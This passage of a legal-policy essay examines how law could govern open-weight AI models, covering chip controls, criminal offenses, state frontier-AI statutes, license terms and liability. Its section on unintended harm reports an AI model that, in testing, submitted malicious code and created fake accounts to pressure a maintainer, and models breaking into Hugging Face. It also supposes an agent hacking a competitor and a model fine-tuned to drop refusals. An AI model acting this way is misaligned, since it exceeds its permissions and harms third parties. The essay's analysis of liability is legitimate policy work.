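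Export controls already cover advanced chips, which are an attractive alternative to controlling model files because nobody can copy a chip over the internet and large data centers are hard to hide. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes building controls into the hardware. Each chip would produce a tamper-resistant record of what it had run, a process called attestation, and chips could limit large jobs that lacked such a record. Weights could then circulate freely, with checks on how people used them at scale.

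Chips limit who can run the largest models. At half a byte per weight, holding Kimi K3.1 Pro in memory would take more than 60 of the 24-gigabyte graphics cards that hobbyists use to make adapters. But this advantage is temporary. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card match the leading models within a year. Fine-tuning also takes so little computing power that a limit on large jobs would not cover it.

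Smuggling also weakens restrictions. By December 2025, American prosecutors had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted chips within eight months. *The Open-Weight Paradox* uses this case to show that restrictions drive trade underground, but the case is equally evidence against chip controls, the paper's preferred approach. Smuggled chips are at least bulky and expensive, and police can remove them from use by seizing them.

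Hardware controls would also have to deal with the chips people already own, which lack these features. A record of what a chip ran also does not reveal the user's purpose. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on medical notes and a criminal who fine-tunes one to write malicious software may leave similar traces, unless the record is so detailed that it exposes patients' information. Chip controls are therefore best suited to identifying who is training the next leading model, and can do almost nothing about an image generator that already runs on a home computer.

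## Rules aimed at users, distributors and developers

Criminal law still applies to a person who runs a model on a home computer, beyond the reach of chip controls. Conduct-based rules can cover people who commit fraud or break into networks, their accomplices, websites that spread the results, and companies that build models. Rules that apply further from the harm can take effect sooner, but with weaker evidence that any harm will follow.

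### Punishing the harmful use

A thief who uses a fake letter from a bank to trick people out of money commits fraud, whether the thief or a chatbot wrote it. To convict someone of federal wire fraud, an American prosecutor must prove a scheme to get money or property by deception, an intent to defraud, and the use of electronic communications across state lines. The prosecutor doesn't have to show that the victim lost anything, nor which model the thief used, who published it or whether its weights are speech.

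Legislatures have created new offenses for harms that older laws missed and AI made common. The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, and it covers fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from a real picture. If the person is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the image was not a matter of public concern and that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it. The maximum sentence is two years for images of adults and three for images of minors. The act also punishes threats to publish, but not making a fake and keeping it, so the police usually cannot use it until someone threatens to publish the picture or puts it online.

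### Attempt, conspiracy and aiding

Inchoate offenses let the state act earlier, but asking a model how hospital networks work, or even how to break into one, is probably only preparation, which falls short of an attempt under both the American and the English test even if the user intends the crime.

The result changes if the user gives the order to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. The user has then done everything that the crime requires of them. The Model Penal Code lists getting an "innocent agent" to carry out part of a crime as an act that can count as a substantial step. A court might decide that this phrase covers only people, but the AI agent would then be a tool, like a computer virus, and someone who releases a virus has gone well beyond preparation. The user's guilt is therefore fairly clear. The practical problem is that an agent may begin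 its attack minutes after receiving the order, whereas a burglar may spend days between buying a crowbar and forcing a window.

AI weakens the law of conspiracy more seriously. A conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people and, under the general federal statute, an act by one of them to advance it. That act can be trivial, so the police can often intervene much sooner than they could for an attempt. But a model is not a person and can't enter an agreement. Someone who uses a model for work that once required a programmer and a forger has no one to conspire with, and the police also lose two potential informants. For the most serious crimes, a legislature could punish preparation by a person acting alone, as English law already does for terrorism.

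A person who helps someone commit a federal crime is guilty of aiding it only if they intend the crime to succeed. The US Supreme Court has been reluctant to treat suppliers of general products as accomplices. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed by the Islamic State in an Istanbul nightclub sued social media companies whose services the group had used. The justices unanimously held that offering the group the same service as everyone else did not amount to aiding the attack. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), they unanimously rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided illegal sales by supplying dealers they knew to be corrupt.

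Both were civil cases, but the Court drew on principles of criminal law. Those principles strongly protect a developer that publishes a general model, since the developer usually doesn't even know who downloads it. They give much less protection to someone who fine-tunes a model at the request of a ransomware gang.

### Duties on distributors

The Take It Down Act also requires websites and apps that host users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty, which took effect in May 2026. It has to prove only that the platform received a valid request and failed to comply reasonably, not that the platform intended harm or knew about the image before the request.

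This duty puts some lawful speech at risk. Anyone requesting removal must sign the request, identify the image and state a good-faith belief that it was published without consent. But the act sets no specific penalty for a false request and does not require the platform to hear from whoever posted the image. Because the act protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith, while a platform that wrongly leaves up a nonconsensual image risks a penalty, a cautious company will remove doubtful images. Even so, a duty that starts with a complaint burdens far fewer people than a duty to inspect every upload.

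The removal duty covers images but not the tools that make them. If a woman's classmates train an adapter on her photographs, she can have each image it generates taken down, but the act does not require a model repository to remove the adapter. Congress could extend the duty to adapters that depict an identifiable person. Because no one can yet reliably confirm from an adapter's weights whom it depicts, the repository would have to rely on names, sample images and the requester's claim.

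### Duties on the largest developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

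SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition includes a simple test of marginal risk, because it excludes risks from information that a model provides if substantially similar information is already public. The attorney general can seek a penalty against a company that missed a deadline, made a materially false statement or broke its own framework, without proving that anyone was hurt.

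New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It sets the same revenue threshold but requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. None of the three laws requires developers to ask permission before releasing a model.

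When companies write their own frameworks, a developer can lower its risk of breaking its promises by promising less. Independent audits would help more if the auditor could judge whether the framework was adequate as well as whether the company had followed it.

The penalties are also small. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that the state laws cap a developer's liability at $1 million to $3 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% to 0.6% of revenue. IAPP contrasts this with a federal draft that would have allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a single violation lasting a month could have cost the same company up to 6% of its annual revenue. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identifies the draft as the Great American AI Act of 2026, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.

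In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the original cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with the developer's size, including independent audits and incident reports. The July version aimed for uniform national standards instead of differing state laws, but Trahan's later revision would leave stronger state laws in place.

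Two other proposals go further. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators wanted AI companies to owe a duty of care, and their draft would override state AI laws. The SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

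A breach of a duty of care is harder to prove than a missed report, because someone has to show what a reasonable developer would have done. In an ordinary negligence lawsuit, the claimant must also show that the breach caused an injury. Reporting duties suit hosted models much better than open weights, because a developer that has published its weights learns how people use them mostly from the news.

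### The case for regulating use

Many people in the AI industry think the law should mostly leave developers alone and concentrate on misuse. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, argues that when someone hurts a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not create separate rules for making hammers. Similarly, American law regulated websites but not the protocols that carry data across the internet. Perault adds that rules on development hurt small companies most, because they cannot afford dozens of lawyers, and that prosecutors need technical training more than new statutes. Perault works for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI startups and would gain from lighter rules on them, so the argument should be checked carefully.

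Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research company Answer.AI, argued against SB 1047 in 2024 by distinguishing releasing a model from deploying it in a product or service. He said the law should regulate deployment because weights do nothing until somebody builds them into a system. In February 2026, John deVadoss also argued in IEEE Spectrum for regulating uses, with stricter duties for riskier ones, partly because nobody can recall published weights.

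These arguments are convincing for fraud, harassment and most other ordinary crimes, which are common, do limited damage each time, and often leave an offender the police can find. The arguments are much weaker for rare disasters. In 1984, the economist Steven Shavell explained that the threat of paying for harm afterwards is a poor substitute for safety rules when the person responsible is unlikely to face a lawsuit or cannot pay for the damage. Suppose someone with $200,000 causes $500 million in damage and has a 10% chance of being caught. Their expected payment is $20,000, or 0.004% of the harm. Prison adds some deterrence, but not for a person who expects to die in the attack or lives in a country that won't extradite them.

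Howard's distinction has a related weakness. A hospital that deploys a model can comply with rules on deployment, but those rules are unlikely to stop an attacker who is already willing to break other laws from deploying the same model.

Rules on use can also burden more people than rules on models. A rule on how employers use hiring software applies to every employer that buys it, whereas a rule on the most advanced models applies to a handful of companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan say the compliance costs of rules on use discourage businesses from adopting AI, which in turn hurts developers. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required businesses to assess the effects of AI systems they used for important decisions such as hiring. Texas instead passed a narrower law, HB 149, which forbids developing or deploying AI with certain harmful intentions, such as encouraging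 people to commit crimes.

The disagreement is partly about what "regulating use" means. Perault mainly wants to enforce existing laws against people who do harm, which puts almost no burden on lawful users. Ball and Ramakrishnan object to paperwork for lawful users. Their objection could apply to DeVadoss's proposal, because it would impose duties on people who have done nothing wrong.

### Regulating the company

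Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a third option, in which the law covers a company because of its size and regulates its conduct. The trigger might be the company's annual spending on AI research or computing power. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way, since their products change too quickly for regulators to write rules for each one.

Their main argument against triggers based on a model is that the computing power used in training is becoming a worse measure of what a model can do. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Training calculations are also hard to count, because a developer may restart a failed run or use one model to write the training data for another, and lawmakers would have to decide which calculations to include.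 States might decide this differently, and companies could adjust their methods to stay below the threshold.

Rules on the company can also cover dangers that do not come from any particular model. For example, a company may discover a training method that would let a rival build dangerous systems cheaply, or employ somebody who wants to sabotage its safety controls. Hashim and colleagues report that one such rule, in the SAFE AI Act, would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. In effect, the government could forbid a company from handing over its AI research entirely to AI.

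This approach suits hazards that only a rich company can create. It would not cover a hobbyist with an adapter or a small company that found a cheap way to build a powerful model, and a foreign developer with no American business could ignore it. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not offer it as a complete system, and they note that identity fraud and distributing CSAM are already crimes. The state laws combine the two approaches by using both computing power and revenue to decide who has the main duties.

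### Why license terms are a weak substitute

Developers already forbid many harmful uses in their contracts. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, counted 127 different prohibited uses in the policies of 30 developers. The policies varied a great deal. Anthropic listed 69 prohibited uses and the company Writer listed 14. Only seven of the 30 explicitly mentioned weapons.

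Such terms are useful for hosted models, because a company can suspend the account of a customer who breaks them, but they are much less useful for open weights. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that courts would enforce many of these terms. A license normally permits something that copyright would otherwise forbid, but copyright probably does not protect model weights, because it requires a human author. Without copyright, the developer has to rely on a contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it and not someone who gets a modified copy from a stranger.

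Many popular models have no such terms. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* looked at the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, and 61.4% used permissive open-source licenses. A standard license like Apache 2.0 grants such broad rights that a separate policy banning particular uses may conflict with it and have no effect.

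Developers also have little reason to sue. Henderson and Lemley found that, as of 2024, no developer had sued for damages or a court order against people who broke its terms, although many people had used open image models to make fake nudes. The San Francisco City Attorney, not a model developer, sued the owners of websites that offered to make such images. A developer can cite a ban it never enforces to show that it did not intend the abuse, so the policy may protect the developer more than the public.

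California nevertheless relies on license terms in its AI Transparency Act, which requires developers of covered systems to mark their models' outputs. If a developer licenses its system to another company, the contract must require that company to keep the marking feature. A developer that learns of a violation has 96 hours to revoke the license. This can work between two businesses that know each other, but revoking an anonymous person's license doesn't stop them from using a file they have already downloaded. Henderson and Lemley think legislatures should write the bans themselves, which would at least bind people who never accepted a contract.

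### Harm that nobody intended

Most of these rules assume that an end user intended the harm. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cybersecurity safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face the same month.

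If a person had done either of these things deliberately, prosecutors could have charged attempted hacking in the first case and hacking in the second. The main American hacking statute generally requires someone to intentionally access a computer without permission or intentionally damage one. Even its provision on reckless damage requires intentional access. Neither the testers nor the developers intended these attacks, so nobody had the required intent. A victim could sue for negligence but would need to prove carelessness and a loss. Hugging Face could point to the cost of investigating a real break-in, but the maintainer in the British incident may have lost little more than time.

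According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Under such a rule, victims don't have to find a person who intended the attack, and developers, who know the most about their models and can usually pay, have a strong reason to prevent such behavior. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by AI agents.

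The British incident is a hard case for such a rule because the institute, not the developer, ran the test and chose to connect the model to the internet with its safeguards off. Under an older rule on wild animals, a person who keeps a tiger generally has to pay for the injuries it causes, however careful they were, while the breeder who sold it does not. By analogy, whoever runs an agent should be responsible rather than its developer, at least if they have removed its safeguards. But the developer shaped the agent's behavior far more than a breeder shapes a tiger's, so it seems fairest to make both liable to the victim and let a court divide the cost between them.

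Liability for unintended acts would be hardest on developers of open models, who cannot monitor an agent on someone else's computer or shut it down. If a developer had to pay for everything its published model did, insurance might become so expensive that no company would publish weights. Lawmakers could limit liability to behavior that the developer should have found in testing before release.

The law would also have to decide what counts as unintended. Suppose a user tells an agent to get a competitor's price list "whatever it takes", and the agent breaks into the competitor's network. The user could say they expected a web search. If only the developer were liable, users would have a reason to give vague orders and ask no questions. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, some senators from both parties want users as well as makers to face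 both criminal and civil liability. Criminal punishment for an act that nobody intended or recklessly risked would be unfair, for the reasons that led the Supreme Court to require knowledge in *Staples*. Civil liability is easier to justify because its main purpose is to decide who bears a loss.

### One model and four people

Suppose that in January an American company publishes a general-purpose model that is very good at programming. In March, someone else, the modifier, fine-tunes it to write attack code without refusing. In April, another person, the sharer, finds the new version in a private chat group and uploads it to a public website. In September, an attacker uses it to try to shut down a hospital's network. The hospital's defenses stop the attack, and the police arrest the attacker.

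Under American conduct-based rules, the attacker is clearly guilty of attempted hacking. The modifier and the sharer are probably guilty of nothing unless they knew of a planned attack and meant to help. Posting a tool for everyone resembles the general service in *Taamneh*, and section 842(p) covers instructions for explosives and certain weapons, not attack code. If the company is large enough for the state laws to cover it, it may owe a penalty for failing to follow its safety framework, but the failed attack alone does not prove that it broke the framework.

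An artifact-based system might require a company to get approval before publishing such a model. It might also create an offense, like Britain's generator offense, for models made or adapted for computer attacks. Under these rules, each of the four could be liable before September.

| Person | Type of rule | When liability begins | What the state must prove | Lawful people the rule burdens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
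| Company | Conduct | When it breaks a safety duty | The company was covered and failed in the duty | Large developers |
| Company | Artifact | January, if it publishes without approval | The model needed approval and had none | Developers, and everyone who wanted the model for ordinary work if the government refuses approval |
| Modifier | Conduct | When the attacker takes a substantial step, if the modifier knowingly helped | Knowledge of the plan and intent to help | Almost nobody |
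| Modifier | Artifact | March, on making the new version | The modifier adapted it for attacks | Security testers and researchers |
| Sharer | Conduct | When the attacker takes a substantial step, if the sharer knowingly helped | Knowledge of the plan and intent to help | Almost nobody |
| Sharer | Artifact | April, on having or uploading the file | The file's purpose and, in a fair version, the sharer's knowledge of it | People who store or share models without examining them |
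| Attacker | Conduct | September, on taking a substantial step | Intent to attack and the step | Nobody |
| Attacker | Artifact | On downloading the file | Possession and, in a fair version, knowledge of the file's purpose | Defenders who keep such models to study them |

The artifact-based rules apply up to eight months earlier, but the police might not act then. Nobody outside the chat group knew about the modified model in March. The public upload in April was the first event an investigator was likely to notice, so the realistic gain is about five months. Even then, removing the file would stop the attacker only if they had not already downloaded it and could not find a similar one.

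Civil lawsuits add little here because the attack failed, so the hospital could claim at most the cost of its response. If the attack had succeeded, the hospital would have wanted to sue the company, the only one of the four likely to have enough money to pay damages. A model state law from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, would treat an advanced model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer, unless a third party had "substantially altered" it. The company would argue that the modifier had done so. If cheap fine-tuning counts as a substantial alteration, the developer of an open model can escape liability in many of the cases that matter most, but if it doesn't, the developer pays for changes it did not make. A better test would be whether the model could already write the attack code when the company published it, and the modifier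 removed only its refusals.

The institute's bill also allows joint and several liability, under which the hospital could collect the whole sum from any one responsible party. A separate Future of Life Institute (2026) proposal would impose strict liability on developers of advanced models, so the hospital would not have to prove carelessness. It would also void contracts that force others to cover a developer's losses.

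The company might instead be foreign or bankrupt. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would apply product liability law to AI systems. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that under the bill, a court could hold a deployer, meaning someone who uses or operates the system, liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. In this case the deployer is the attacker, who probably cannot pay. The rule would matter far more to an honest business that runs a Chinese open-weight model and has an accident, because it might have to pay for the developer's mistakes and then try to recover the money in China.

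In Britain, the modifier and the sharer could already face charges under the Computer Misuse Act's offense on hacking tools, which does not ban possession. Prosecutors could charge the sharer in April if messages from the chat group showed that the sharer thought someone was likely to use the model for a computer crime. The attacker's download would be illegal only if the attacker intended at the time to use the model in a crime. A researcher who downloaded the same file to study it would commit no offense.
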